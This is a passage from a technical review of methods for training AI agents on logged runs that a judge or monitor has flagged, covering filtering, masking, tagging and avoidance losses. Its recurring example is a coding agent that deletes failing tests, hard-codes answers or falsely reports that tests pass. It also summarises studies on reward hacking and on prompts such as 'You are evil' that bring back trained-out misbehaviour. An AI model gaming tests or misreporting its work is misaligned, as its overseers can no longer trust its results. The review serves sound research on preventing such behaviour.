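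The procedure tries to correct for this in four steps:

1. A first classifier learns what distinguishes the verified runs from the flagged ones. The method then shifts its numerical representation of each verified run towards the boundary between them, to make it more like a run that the monitor might have flagged.
2. A scoring model learns to rank the verified runs above the flagged ones. Flagged runs that look like false alarms get less weight in this comparison, so that training does not push them to the bottom.
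3. Three such models, trained from different random starting points, rank the flagged runs, and a final model learns their middle ranking.
4. A last adjustment uses similarities among the flagged runs and between them and groups of verified runs.

People then read the flagged runs from the top of the ranking. The main test had 510 flagged runs, 239 of them false alarms. The first 27 in the ranking contained an average of 22.7 false alarms over three training runs, compared with 17 for the best earlier method and 12 for the monitors' own scores. On a larger benchmark, with 4,054 flagged runs and 638 false alarms, the top 5% contained 94 false alarms, compared with 66 for each of the two best earlier methods used alone.

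The ranking's advantage over random selection is smaller lower down the list. The top 104 runs in the main test contained 65 false alarms, compared with about 49 expected in a random selection of the same size. Removing those 65 would raise the precision of the flagged set from 53% to 61%, while removing the false alarms found in 104 random runs would raise it to 59%. Discarding all of the top 104 without reading them would raise it to 57% and lose 39 genuine cases. Yan and colleagues propose the ranking only as an aid to human review and do not use it to change the monitor's decisions.

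They also compared it with a second reading by Qwen2.5-7B, which found 18 false alarms in its first 27 runs and 50 in its first 104. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and a current leading model might do much better.

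## Leaving out, masking or marking flagged behaviour

Filtering leaves flagged runs out of the training data. It suits cases where undesirable behaviour is rare, because the unflagged runs are then usually fairly clean. Masking keeps the flagged runs and removes only the flagged steps from the loss. Marking also keeps them, but tags every run as good or bad during training, and the model is then prompted for good behaviour after training. Unlike avoidance training, none of these methods directly lowers the probability of a flagged action.

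### Three losses and one run

Behavioural cloning minimises −log π(aₜ | sₜ), summed over every step t of every run i. For a language-model agent, the situation sₜ is the task plus everything recorded before step t. Each method changes one part of the sum.

*Leaving out* gives each run a weight uᵢ, which is 0 if the judge flagged the run and 1 otherwise:

L = −Σᵢ uᵢ Σₜ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

*Masking* gives each step a weight wᵢₜ, which is 0 for a flagged step and 1 for any other:

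L = −Σᵢ Σₜ wᵢₜ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

The policy still reads the flagged step as part of later situations, but does not learn to produce it.

*Marking* adds a tag cᵢ to the policy's input, either "good" or "bad":

L = −Σᵢ Σₜ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ, cᵢ)

After training, the developer always sets the tag to "good".

A coding agent might delete a failing test, then abandon that approach and fix the bug. The judge flags the deletion, which means the whole run is flagged too. The table shows which steps the policy learns to copy.

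| Step | Leaving out | Masking | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Runs the tests and sees one fail | No | Yes | Under the "bad" tag |
| 2. Deletes the failing test | No | No | Under the "bad" tag |
| 3. Restores the test | No | Yes | Under the "bad" tag |
| 4. Corrects the function | No | Yes | Under the "bad" tag |

Only masking teaches the policy to recover from the deletion when it is acting normally. But if the agent had followed the deletion with a misleading report that all tests pass, and the judge had flagged only the deletion, masking would also teach the policy to write that report.

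Test deletion can still become rarer under all three methods. The probabilities of the possible actions in a situation add up to one, so training on other runs in which the agent responds to a failing test by correcting the code can make deletion less likely. If the log has no such runs, the policy may keep whatever tendency to delete tests it had before training.

### Leaving out steps or whole runs

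Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024) describe an early version of the proposal's pipeline in *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*. They had an agent attempt tasks in a simulated kitchen (ALFWorld), a text-based science laboratory (ScienceWorld) and a street-navigation benchmark (Touchdown). GPT-4 read stretches of 20 steps and listed the ones that helped with the task. They fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter model to reproduce these judgements, then used it to pick steps for the agent to imitate alongside the original demonstrations.

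This raised the success rate from 62.6% to 64.1% in the kitchen, from 45.8% to 47.1% in the laboratory and from 57.5% to 59.7% on the streets. When the small judge also picked steps from the agent's attempts at the test tasks, one more round of training raised the rates to 74.6%, 49.3% and 62.8%. Having GPT-4 write the actions itself, with the same limit on how much text it produced, gave worse results than using the small judge on all three benchmarks.

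The small judge agreed well with GPT-4 on the kitchen tasks, with an F1 of 93, but poorly on the street tasks, with an F1 of 44. The agent still improved on the street tasks, perhaps because the demonstrations stayed in the training data and limited the damage from badly chosen steps. The agent makes new runs for the judge to assess, so the method is not offline. The judge picks out helpful steps, so it would leave out harmless detours as well as harmful steps.

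Selecting parts of runs matters most when good and bad behaviour occur in the same run. Beck (2025), in *Offline RLAIF*, built an extreme case with a simulated pendulum that the policy has to swing upright. In each of 500 recorded runs, a competent controller acted for 300 steps and one that drove the pendulum downwards acted for another 300, in random order. Beck cut the runs into segments and had GPT-4o estimate from a series of images how likely each segment was to show success. The policy imitated the segments that scored above a threshold, and higher-scoring segments had more weight in the loss.

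| What the policy imitated | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Everything | 33% |
| Whole runs that passed the filter | 13% |
| Segments that passed the filter | 73% |

Whole-run labels cannot help with this dataset because every run contains 300 good steps and 300 bad ones, which the filter can only keep or remove together. The drop from 33% to 13% is less certain, since Beck trained each policy 15 times and the difference is between 5 successes and 2.

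The segment filter also dropped any segment just before a failed one, on the assumption that the cause of a failure precedes its visible effect. Without this rule, success fell from 73% to 13%. A judge of coding runs could need a similar rule, because it may notice a deleted test only when the test count changes several steps later. Beck tested a single toy task and designed the data to need segment labels, so the result is weak evidence of how much such labels would help with ordinary logs.

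### Masking the harmful steps

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) tested masking for coding agents, using 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs recorded from a stronger agent. A critic, Claude Sonnet 4 with a prompt, read each failed run and labelled every step good, unnecessary or harmful. Labelling cost $660, or about 13 cents a run. Training then skipped the loss on the harmful steps. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, initially resolved 7.0% of the 500 real software issues in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The table gives the share it resolved after training.

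| Training runs | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Failed | 28.5% |
| Successful and failed | 28.5% |
| Successful and failed, both masked | 29.4% |
| Failed, masked | 29.7% |
| Successful | 30.9% |
| Successful, plus failed ones masked | 32.2% |

Masking the failed runs beat leaving them out by 1.3 percentage points. Retraining on the same data with a different random seed changed the result by 1.1 points on average, so a gain this small is hard to distinguish from random variation. The models trained only on failed runs give stronger evidence for masking, because both models trained with it did better than all three trained without it. The models trained on successful runs alone and on successful plus masked failed runs both solved 45.8% of issues at least once in seven attempts. Adding the masked runs seems to have made the model more reliable on issues it could already solve.

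On 444 steps that people had labelled, only 60% of the critic's "harmful" flags were correct, and it missed 72% of the harmful steps. Slinko and colleagues estimate that up to 24% of the steps in failed runs are mistakes, while the critic flagged 7.1%. If 60% of those flags were right, masking only reduced mistakes from 24% to about 21% of the steps the model copied, though the critic may have caught the most damaging mistakes.

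Masking the successful runs as well lowered the result from 32.2% to 29.4%. One likely reason is that harmful steps are rarer in successful runs, which would lower the critic's precision there. The prompt may have made this worse by having the critic compare each step with the shortest correct solution and count irrelevant files as harmful. An agent has to open some irrelevant files while searching for the bug.

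*SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) masked steps in successful runs without this problem. It flagged steps that triggered an error message, such as malformed commands, but not steps where the error came from running tests or reproducing the bug. Masking raised the share of resolved issues by 2.0 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 2.2 for a 32-billion-parameter one. Error messages are a much more reliable sign of a mistake than a critic's opinion, but they can't be used to detect test tampering, since deleting a test causes no error.

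*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, a JetBrains Research blog post about the work by Slinko and colleagues, describes the critic's strictness as a balance to tune for each dataset. A lenient critic leaves mistakes in the loss, which brings the result closer to training on everything, while a stricter one masks useful steps until little of the failed runs remains. Developers can adjust the strictness through the prompt or a threshold on the critic's confidence. The two studies did not compare levels of strictness, so the drop from masking successful runs is the best available hint of how much harm too many flags can do.

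### Finding useful actions by trying them

Another way to tell useful steps from harmful ones is to test whether a model can finish the task after them. In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, partly on failed runs by GPT-4. They started the small model from several points along each failed run and had it try to finish the task. If it could not solve the task from the beginning but succeeded from a later point, they counted GPT-4's actions up to that point as useful. If it succeeded from one point and failed from the next, the actions in between had probably done harm, and they looked for a successful recovery to train the model on.

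In WebShop, a simulated online shop, this method reached a success rate of 58.4%. Training only on successful runs, including new ones from the small model's six attempts per task in each round, reached 53.6%. In ScienceWorld, the figures were 68.5% and 62.5%.

These tests are more direct evidence than a critic's reading of the record, but they require new runs and an environment that the developer can return to an earlier state. They would also mislabel reward hacking. Once the failing test is deleted, the small model can easily "succeed" from that point, so the method would count the deletion as useful.

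### Marking good and bad

Earlier work had used tags to control what a language model writes. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used them to separate text that people want from text that they don't. They trained small models from scratch on data that included offensive comments, personal information or badly formatted Python code. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line, and they put a marker for good or bad in front of it, a method they call conditional training. Marking each sentence or line worked substantially better than marking whole documents.

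When asked for good text, the model produced text with an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training. Leaving out documents with low scores was the best or second-best method at reducing undesirable text. However, on two of the three kinds of data it reduced the model's general ability more than any other method.

In principle, leaving out flagged runs and marking them lead to the same behaviour under the "good" tag. With marking, the loss for that tag is smallest when π(a | s, good) equals the share of unflagged runs in situation s that continue with action a. Imitating only the unflagged runs has the same target. In practice, the results can differ because the model uses most of the same parameters for both tags. Skills learned from flagged runs can improve its behaviour under the "good" tag, and bad habits can worsen it.

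Both effects appear in Negative-Aware Training, which Wang and colleagues introduced in *Learning From Failure*. They added a sentence to each task asking for a correct solution if the recorded run had succeeded, or an incorrect one if it had failed. After training, they always asked for a correct solution. The table gives the average accuracy of Llama 2 models, using a calculator, on four sets of maths problems. There were 10,000 failed runs.

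| Training runs | 7B, 2,000 successes | 7B, 5,000 successes | 13B, 5,000 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 55.9% | 64.2% | 70.8% |
| With untagged failures | 63.4% | 65.0% | 69.1% |
| With tagged failures | 64.6% | 67.4% | 71.3% |

With 2,000 successes, most of the large gain came from adding the failures, and tagging them contributed just over one point. With more successes or a larger model, tagging mattered more but the total gain shrank. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, accuracy was 55.4% with successes only, 62.4% with untagged failures added and 65.8% with tagged failures added. The published version, *NAT* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025), found the same order on maths with different training settings. Tagging also beat direct preference optimisation, a form of avoidance training, by about six points.

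The wording of the tags made almost no difference, because they only had to distinguish the two kinds of run. Two random strings worked as well as "correct" and "incorrect", and so did swapping the two words.

The model trained with tagged failures still learned some bad habits from them. It made errors in 7.9% of its tool calls, compared with 3.6% for the model trained only on successes. The successful runs had an error rate of about 4%, so a model that fully separated them from the failed runs should have stayed near that figure. The tags did reduce the problem, since the model trained on the untagged mixture made errors in 10.5% of its calls.

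The quality of the failed runs mattered more than the tags. The 10,000 failures came from GPT-3.5, a much stronger model than the models being trained. When Wang and colleagues replaced them with failures from a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, accuracy was lower than with training on successes only, by 3.2 points with 2,000 successes and 6.2 points with 5,000. This is a problem for developers who want to train an agent on its own logs, because those failures come from a model no better than the one they are training.

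Lan and colleagues also found that tagging could fail even when the runs came from a stronger model. On their larger WebShop dataset, training on successful GPT-4 runs gave a success rate of 46.4%, while adding the failures gave 37.2% with or without tags. In ScienceWorld, training on tagged successes and failures gave 54.0%, compared with 61.0% for successes only. On a smaller WebShop dataset with 1,045 successes, all three approaches gave about 40%. These tasks need longer sequences of actions than the maths problems, and one tag for a whole run does not show which actions to avoid.

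### Does leaving out waste useful data?

The amount of data that filtering removes depends on what the judge flags. Slinko and colleagues took their runs from a collection in which 61% had failed, so leaving out failures would discard most of the collection. In the earlier example of 10,000 runs with 4% test tampering, the judge flagged 416 runs, and leaving those out would shrink the training set by only about 4%.

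Tao and colleagues found that some failed runs were worth keeping, while low-quality successful runs could be dropped without measurable loss. Removing the low-quality runs, such as those that passed by modifying the tests, took out about 500 of 14,600 and raised the share of issues the model resolved from 40.4% to 41.0%. Adding 4,000 failed runs in which the agent had at least found the right file raised it to 42.2%. These figures don't measure how often the model tampered with tests.

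The other half of the objection is that a policy trained only on good runs does not learn what to avoid or how to recover. Lan and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Their model could complete a shopping task from the beginning, but not after GPT-3.5 had clicked on the wrong lamp. The recorded run included the step the model needed, which was to go back and search again. Masking keeps such recoveries in the training data, while leaving out the whole run removes them.

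A trajectory with a good outcome can also contain reasoning that the developer would not want the policy to learn. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 forum post, researchers had a model solve coding problems under a prompt that encouraged hacking. They kept 146 solutions that did not hack and trained models on them without that prompt. GPT-4o then hacked more than before. GPT-4.1, which had started with a high rate of hacking, hacked less, but still more than after ordinary training. In the kept solutions, 32% of the reasoning stated an intention to pass the tests. So a judge that reads only the final code can label every outcome correctly and still let through reasoning that encourages hacking. Removing this reasoning might solve the problem, but the researchers had not yet tested that.

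### Bad behaviour on request

The main objection to marking is that the developer deliberately trains the policy to misbehave when given the "bad" tag. The developer can keep the tag secret from users, especially if it is a random string, but other inputs may trigger the same behaviour.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested a method similar to tagging. The researchers trained a model on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics too, and began each example with an instruction telling the model that it was a malicious assistant. When prompted without that instruction, the trained model rarely misbehaved. But the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the bad behaviour back, and even "You write secure code" brought back some of it.

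Korbak and colleagues' results are more favourable to marking. They had another language model search for prompts that provoked undesirable text. Models trained with good and bad markers were among the hardest to provoke, along with those trained on filtered data. All the methods left weaknesses, and after ten rounds the search was still finding prompts that provoked worse text.

Leaving out flagged runs does not fully avoid the problem, because the bad runs the judge misses stay in the training data untagged. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, the model gave almost no harmful answers to standard test questions. When a prompt asked it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the insecure examples, 22.3% of its answers were harmful. The effect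 persisted with as little as 5% insecure code.

A filtered log may contain far less bad behaviour than that. In the earlier examples, undesirable runs made up 0.6% to 0.8% of the unflagged set, and it is unclear from Dubiński and colleagues' results whether so few would have the same effect. Still, a developer who tests a filtered policy only on ordinary tasks could miss any remaining bad behaviour. The tests should also include situations like those in the flagged runs, such as a failing test that the agent has permission to delete.

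## Training a policy to move away from flagged behaviour

A negative demonstration shows a policy what to avoid but not what to do instead. Suppose a coding agent faces a failing test and can delete the test, hard-code the expected answer, or correct the function. A flagged run in which the agent deleted the test is a reason to make deletion less likely. Because the three probabilities add up to one, at least one of the others has to rise, but the flagged run contains no evidence about which of them is better. Avoidance training therefore needs a second source of information, such as good demonstrations, the rest of the log, or a copy of the original policy.

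### Lowering one probability

The simplest form of avoidance training reverses behavioural cloning and minimises log π(a | s) for each flagged action. A language model gives every option i a score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

πᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If training adjusts the scores directly, a step of size η lowers the flagged action's score by η(1 − π) and raises every other action's score by η · π, where π is the current probability of the action whose score is changing. The alternatives that were already most likely gain the most, regardless of how good they are. The table starts from invented probabilities and uses η = 1.

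| Steps | Delete the test | Hard-code the answer | Correct the function | log π(delete) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | −0.5 |
| 1 | 44% | 44% | 12% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 7% | 83% | 10% | −2.6 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 97.5% | 2.3% | −6.1 |

After five steps, the agent almost never deletes the test, but it nearly always hard-codes the answer and is less likely to correct the function than before.

The last column shows a second problem. The logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, so this loss can always fall further, and training keeps lowering the probability of deletion long after it has become negligible. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* gives this as a reason for rejecting the loss. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The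 KL divergence has no upper bound, so training a policy simply to maximise its divergence from bad behaviour is very unstable.

Good demonstrations show the policy what to do instead of the flagged behaviour. If other runs show the agent correcting the function, and imitating them has at least as much weight in the loss as avoiding deletion, the probability taken from deletion moves to correction. The combined loss still has no minimum, so something else has to limit how far training lowers the probability of deletion.

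### Losses that level off

Trajectory classification limits the push by comparing the policy with a *reference policy*, which is a fixed copy trained to imitate the entire log. Apart from a scaling factor, the score of a run is

ψ(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ · log [π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)]

where γ is a number just below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The loss is −log σ(ψ) for a desirable run and −log(1 − σ(ψ)) for an undesirable one, with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Neither can fall below zero.

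The strength of the push against an undesirable run is proportional to σ(ψ). Ignoring the discount, σ(ψ) is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.09 once the run is ten times less likely under the policy than under the reference policy, and 0.01 once it is a hundred times less likely. Training therefore almost stops pushing against a run that the policy has already made much less likely.

The loss lowers the probability of every action in an undesirable run, including harmless ones such as opening a file. Training on desirable runs raises the probability of those harmless actions again, provided the runs contain similar situations. The discount could make the loss less effective against reward hacking, because agents often do honest work first and cheat later, and later steps get less weight. If γ is 0.99, a step 100 steps into the run has only 37% of the weight of the first.

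The method was tested on 38 simulated tasks, in which robots run or circle and cars drive through traffic. The simulator records a reward for progress and a cost for unsafe behaviour. The table gives the average reward and cost for each of the three task families, scaled so that a cost below 1 meets the safety limit.

| Tasks | Imitate all runs | Imitate safe runs only | Trajectory classification |
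|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym | 0.46, cost 3.03 | 0.34, cost 0.75 | 0.40, cost 0.92 |
| BulletGym | 0.64, cost 3.36 | 0.52, cost 0.82 | 0.61, cost 0.52 |
| MetaDrive | 0.42, cost 2.06 | 0.18, cost 0.58 | 0.53, cost 0.55 |

The middle column shows results for filtering with perfect labels. Trajectory classification earned more reward than filtering in all three families and stayed within the average cost limit. But it used the recorded rewards to pick the best safe runs, whereas the filtered policy imitated good and mediocre safe runs alike. Some of the gain must come from that selection, so the comparison overstates the value of the negative demonstrations.

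Other tests show that the method depends on having runs besides the undesirable ones, and on the imitation training that produces the reference policy. Training on undesirable runs alone usually produced a policy with very low reward, and in one task a very high cost too. In the eight BulletGym tasks, leaving out the imitation training lowered the average reward from 0.61 to 0.12 and raised the average cost from 0.52 to 2.71.

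Developers of language models commonly use a related loss called *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO. It takes a preferred action a⁺ and a rejected action a⁻ in the same situation:

L = −log σ( β · [ log π(a⁺ | s) / π_ref(a⁺ | s) − log π(a⁻ | s) / π_ref(a⁻ | s) ] )

The constant β sets how sensitive the loss is to the difference. Because the loss depends only on this difference, it can fall while the preferred action becomes less likely. The agent initially deletes the test 60% of the time and corrects the function 10% of the time. If training reduces these to 0.6% and 5%, the loss with β = 1 drops from 0.69 to 0.02, even though the agent now hard-codes the answer 94% of the time.

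Adding ordinary imitation of the preferred actions prevents this. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) used this combination to adapt DPO to simulated control tasks, starting from a policy that already performed well. It reports 60% to 92% fewer safety violations and catastrophic failures, with little loss of performance. Without the imitation term, performance collapsed.

DPO also needs two actions for each situation, and a log usually contains one. Verma and colleagues used the current policy to generate the other. They treated the generated action as worse if the recorded run was safe and as better if the recorded run was unsafe. This guess is noisy: by their count, the share of comparisons with contradictory safety labels fell during training only from about 70% to 62% in one task and from 54% to 38% in another. An agent log with many runs of the same task would allow comparisons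 between recorded runs, but those runs are rarely in the same situation after the first few steps.

### Copying some steps more than others

Many avoidance methods imitate the logged behaviour but give less weight to steps that resemble the negative demonstrations, without explicitly lowering the probability of any action. They usually train on a small set of runs known to be undesirable and a much larger unlabelled set that contains both good and bad behaviour.

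*Discriminator-weighted imitation* first trains a classifier, the discriminator, to estimate how likely a step is to be undesirable. If d(s, a) is its estimate, the policy's loss is

L = −Σ (1 − d(s, a)) · log π(a | s)

summed over the unlabelled steps. A deletion with d = 0.9 has a tenth of the weight of a step with d = 0.

The unlabelled set can't simply serve as examples of good behaviour, because some of it is bad. The discriminator's loss corrects for this with an assumed undesirable share q, similar to prevalence but for steps. Suppose "all" is how often a step occurs in the unlabelled set and "undesirable" is how often it occurs in the negative demonstrations. A perfectly trained discriminator then gives d = q · undesirable / all, and the policy imitates behaviour in proportion to

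all − q · undesirable

SafeDICE starts from almost the same expression. Jang and colleagues treat the unlabelled data as a mixture of good and undesirable behaviour and solve for the good part:

good = (all − q · undesirable) / (1 − q)

The table applies this to invented frequencies for the failing-test situation, with q = 25%.

| Action | All runs | Undesirable runs | Recovered good behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
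| Correct the function | 70% | 20% | 87% |
| Delete the test | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Hard-code the answer | 10% | 0% | 13% |

Hard-coding becomes more common because the negative demonstrations do not include it. The result also depends on q. Estimating q at 10% would leave the probability of deletion at 13%, and estimating it at 30% would make that probability negative.

With discriminator weighting, the developer has to guess q. SafeDICE estimates it by dividing each step's frequency in all runs by its frequency in undesirable runs and taking the smallest result. In this example, the smallest is 20% / 80% for deletion, which gives the correct 25%. The estimate relies on some step occurring often in undesirable runs and almost never in good ones.

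If good runs instead delete a test in 4% of these situations because the user asked for it, the estimate of q rises to about 29%, and the recovered policy never deletes a test. Jang and colleagues prove that the total error is small when good runs rarely take the step in question, and in this example it is 4 percentage points. But all the lost behaviour is legitimate deletion that the developer wanted to keep.

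SafeDICE also requires that some policy could produce the recovered frequencies in the environment, since an agent can't reach a situation without taking the steps that lead there. It then calculates a weight for every recorded step and trains the policy by weighted imitation.

Both methods depend on a discriminator trained on sets of very different sizes. According to *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026), severe imbalance tends to bias a discriminator's decision boundary. The imbalance in that paper is between a few expert runs and many ordinary ones, but a few hundred flagged runs and thousands of unflagged ones would be similarly unbalanced.

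### Maximising the distance

*UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) trains the policy to behave as differently as possible from the undesirable runs. It learns a reward that is low for undesirable behaviour, together with a policy that maximises that reward. Hoang et al. prove that this maximises a statistical distance between the policy's behaviour and the undesirable behaviour, with a regularisation term to restrain the rewards.

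UNIQ's final step is again weighted imitation of the unlabelled runs. It weights each recorded action by exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where Q estimates the long-run reward after that action and V is a baseline for the situation. The weights are always positive, so even UNIQ only chooses which recorded actions to imitate more strongly.

Hoang and colleagues tested UNIQ on simulated robots that move to a goal or press buttons while avoiding hazards. In the versions shown here, 1,600 of the 2,000 unlabelled runs came from an unsafe policy. Each entry gives the return, which measures task performance, followed by the cost.

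| Task | Plain imitation | Discriminator weighting | SafeDICE | UNIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 27.1, cost 49 | 26.9, cost 46 | 27.0, cost 47 | 23.4, cost 27 |
| Car, goal | 34.1, cost 52 | 32.8, cost 47 | 33.5, cost 51 | 27.9, cost 31 |
| Point robot, buttons | 29.2, cost 119 | 28.3, cost 113 | 28.8, cost 115 | 10.3, cost 19 |
| Car, buttons | 21.0, cost 191 | 18.7, cost 178 | 21.4, cost 198 | 5.1, cost 66 |

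With so much unsafe data, discriminator weighting and SafeDICE did little better than plain imitation. UNIQ had by far the lowest safety costs, but it lost 65% and 76% of the return in the two button tasks. Hoang and colleagues explain that the high-return actions in those tasks were mostly unsafe, so a policy that avoids them has few ways left to do well. A coding agent could similarly stop tampering with tests by hardly editing anything, so developers have to measure task success as well as safety.

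In a separate test, UNIQ had a lower cost than a policy that imitated only the safe runs. This is some evidence that negative demonstrations can make a policy safer than perfect filtering does, though they may also reduce its return, as they did elsewhere.

ContraDICE, from Hoang and colleagues' *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, adds good demonstrations. If D is the KL divergence and p is how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action, it minimises

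D(p ‖ good) − λ · D(p ‖ bad)

The second term alone would be unbounded. Written out, the objective becomes

(1 − λ) · Σ p log p − Σ p log(good) + λ · Σ p log(bad)

The last two terms are linear in p, and the first is convex when λ is at most 1, so any minimum the training finds is a global minimum. This condition on λ means the developer has to give the good demonstrations at least as much weight as the bad ones.

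In a single situation with λ = 0.5, the best p is proportional to good² / bad. Suppose good runs correct the function 80% of the time, delete the test 10% of the time and hard-code the answer 10% of the time, while bad runs correct the function 20% of the time, delete the test 70% of the time and hard-code the answer 10% of the time. The resulting policy corrects the function 96.6% of the time, deletes the test 0.4% of the time and hard-codes the answer 3.0% of the time. Unlike in the SafeDICE example, hard-coding also becomes rarer, because good runs correct the function so often.

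Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on 18 datasets of simulated walking, hand movements and kitchen tasks. For the walking tasks, they gave it one expert run, ten bad runs and a large unlabelled set that included 30 more expert runs. They built the other datasets the same way. ContraDICE's average score across the 18 datasets was 94.1, compared with 78.8 for the same method without the bad runs. SafeDICE, which cannot use the expert run, scored 19.5. A simple adaptation of discriminator weighting that used all three sets scored 9.2.

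The 15-point gain is good evidence that negative demonstrations can help when a trusted good demonstration is available. However, the bad runs came from less skilled policies, including random ones, so they show incompetence rather than harm. Unflagged runs are not expert demonstrations, so a developer using ContraDICE would have to find some good runs and check them.

### Learning a cost from the negative runs

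Another approach is to work out which steps make the negative runs bad and penalise those steps. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) does this with 50 negative runs and a larger set of unlabelled runs with varying costs. All the runs perform the task reasonably well.

1. A cost model gives each step a number between 0 and 1. The estimated cost C(τ) of a run is the discounted sum of these numbers.
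2. Training compares a negative run N with an unlabelled run U. The model's probability that N is worse is exp(C(N)) / [exp(C(N)) + exp(C(U))], and training raises it. In practice the comparisons use segments of five steps.
3. A second loss encourages the model to represent steps from the same segment similarly.
4. A further model, Q_c, learns the long-run cost of each action, including what follows from it.
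5. The policy imitates the unlabelled runs with a penalty for expected cost:

L = −log π(a | s) + λ · Q_c(s, π(s))

OSIL penalises the action that the policy itself would choose, so it can steer the policy away from an action as well as reduce how much the policy copies it. The weight λ rises when the policy's choices look less safe than the recorded ones and falls when they look safer.

Some comparisons in step 2 are wrong, because an unlabelled run can be as bad as a negative one. The method only needs the negative runs to be worse on average. In the walking task, the negative runs had a mean cost of 616, compared with 125 for the unlabelled runs, and the learned costs matched the true ones well. In the swimming task, the means were 155 and 110, and the learned costs only partially matched the true ones.

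Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on six tasks. In three, a simulated body has to move fast without breaking a speed limit, and in the other three, a point robot circles, reaches goals or presses buttons. On average, OSIL reduced cost by a factor of nearly 2.8 compared with the best competing method, without losing return. Its safety was close to that of a method with access to the true rewards and costs. SafeDICE mostly performed like plain imitation, which Burnwal and colleagues attribute to its assumption that every run is either low-cost or high-cost. As they reduced the number of negative runs from 50 to 5 in one task, performance gradually declined.

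An earlier method by the same team compares groups of runs. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, draw K runs from the negative set and K from the unlabelled set, then train the cost model to give the first group a higher average cost. If a share g of the unlabelled runs are good, the second group contains at least one good run with probability

1 − (1 − g)ᴷ

With g = 10%, this probability is 10% for a single run and 99.9% for a group of 64. Larger groups therefore make the comparison more likely to point the right way, assuming the negative runs all have similar costs. In the swimming task, larger groups produced safer policies, up to a point.

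SafeMIL then imitates each unlabelled run with weight exp(−C(τ) / β), so a run with a high estimated cost contributes little. It was the safest method in the three speed-limit tasks and the goal task. It was competitive in the other two, although a simpler method that compares runs one pair at a time was safer in the circling task.

The data made the problem easier than it would be in most logs, because the negative runs came from the highest-cost quarter, the good runs came from the lowest-cost quarter, and the middle half was left out. OSIL's unlabelled runs covered the full range of costs, which is more realistic.

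### When the negatives include ordinary failures

All these methods need negative runs that share a recognisable fault. Burnwal and colleagues tested this requirement by adding low-reward runs to the negative set in the circling and goal tasks, and none of the methods, including OSIL, learned a safe policy.

They give two reasons. A small negative set can't cover all the ways a robot can fail to reach its goal, such as standing still, going back and forth or heading in any wrong direction. Including these failures also leaves fewer examples of unsafe behaviour in the set. However, the unlabelled set also changed to include low-reward runs, and the test does not separate the effect of that change from the other two. The test covers only two tasks, so it suggests that mixed labels can do harm but does not measure how much.

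The problem could be severe for a coding agent. At the rates discussed earlier, failed runs would outnumber runs that tampered with tests by about eighteen to one. If a judge used one label for both, a random sample of 50 correctly flagged runs would contain about three tampering runs, and the policy would learn mostly about the many ways honest attempts fail.

Trajectory classification includes low-reward safe runs among its undesirable ones and still works, probably because it has access to the true reward and cost of every run, so its desirable set is clean and its undesirable set includes every unsafe run. Even with this information, including low-reward runs had mixed effects. Their share was varied in two tasks. In one, cost was lowest with none of them, while in the other, adding more reduced both cost and reward.

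A developer who wants to prevent tampering should use only runs flagged for tampering as negative demonstrations. Ordinary failures can go into a separate set for filtering or masking.

### From simulated robots to language agents

The avoidance methods above have mostly learned from labels more accurate than a language-model judge could produce. In the safety tasks, the negative runs were identified by the simulator's true costs or came from a policy known to be unsafe. ContraDICE took its bad runs from datasets known to be of lower quality. No language model labelled the runs, so the results show only how the methods perform with good labels.

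The methods that learn from a small negative set are also designed for data in which the negatives are all bad runs and the remainder mixes good and bad. A judge used to detect rare behaviour produces nearly the reverse. In the earlier log of 10,000 runs, just over half of the flagged set was acceptable, while only 0.6% of the unflagged set was undesirable. UNIQ's advantage over plain imitation came from data in which 80% of the unlabelled runs were unsafe. Once the judge has removed most of the bad runs, such a method has much less to correct for.

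Most of the simulated policies learned their behaviour from the log, so removing bad examples removed most of the source of the bad behaviour. A language model, however, may already tend to tamper with tests before it sees any of the developer's logs. Weighted imitation, like filtering, reduces that tendency only by making other actions more likely. Trajectory classification and DPO can reduce it directly, so they suit this purpose better but are also more dangerous when a flag is wrong.

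Existing work on language agents covers parts of the process of flagging recorded runs with a fine-tuned judge and training a policy away from the flagged behaviour. SEAgent comes closest because it uses a fine-tuned judge, but its agent collects new runs between rounds, so its developers can see and correct the effects of the training. The Qwen Team trained on recorded coding sessions, but the labels came from a prompted model. *NAT* compared tagging with DPO using labels based on known answers, so the comparison provides little evidence about training on a judge's flags.

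### Does training against text also teach it?

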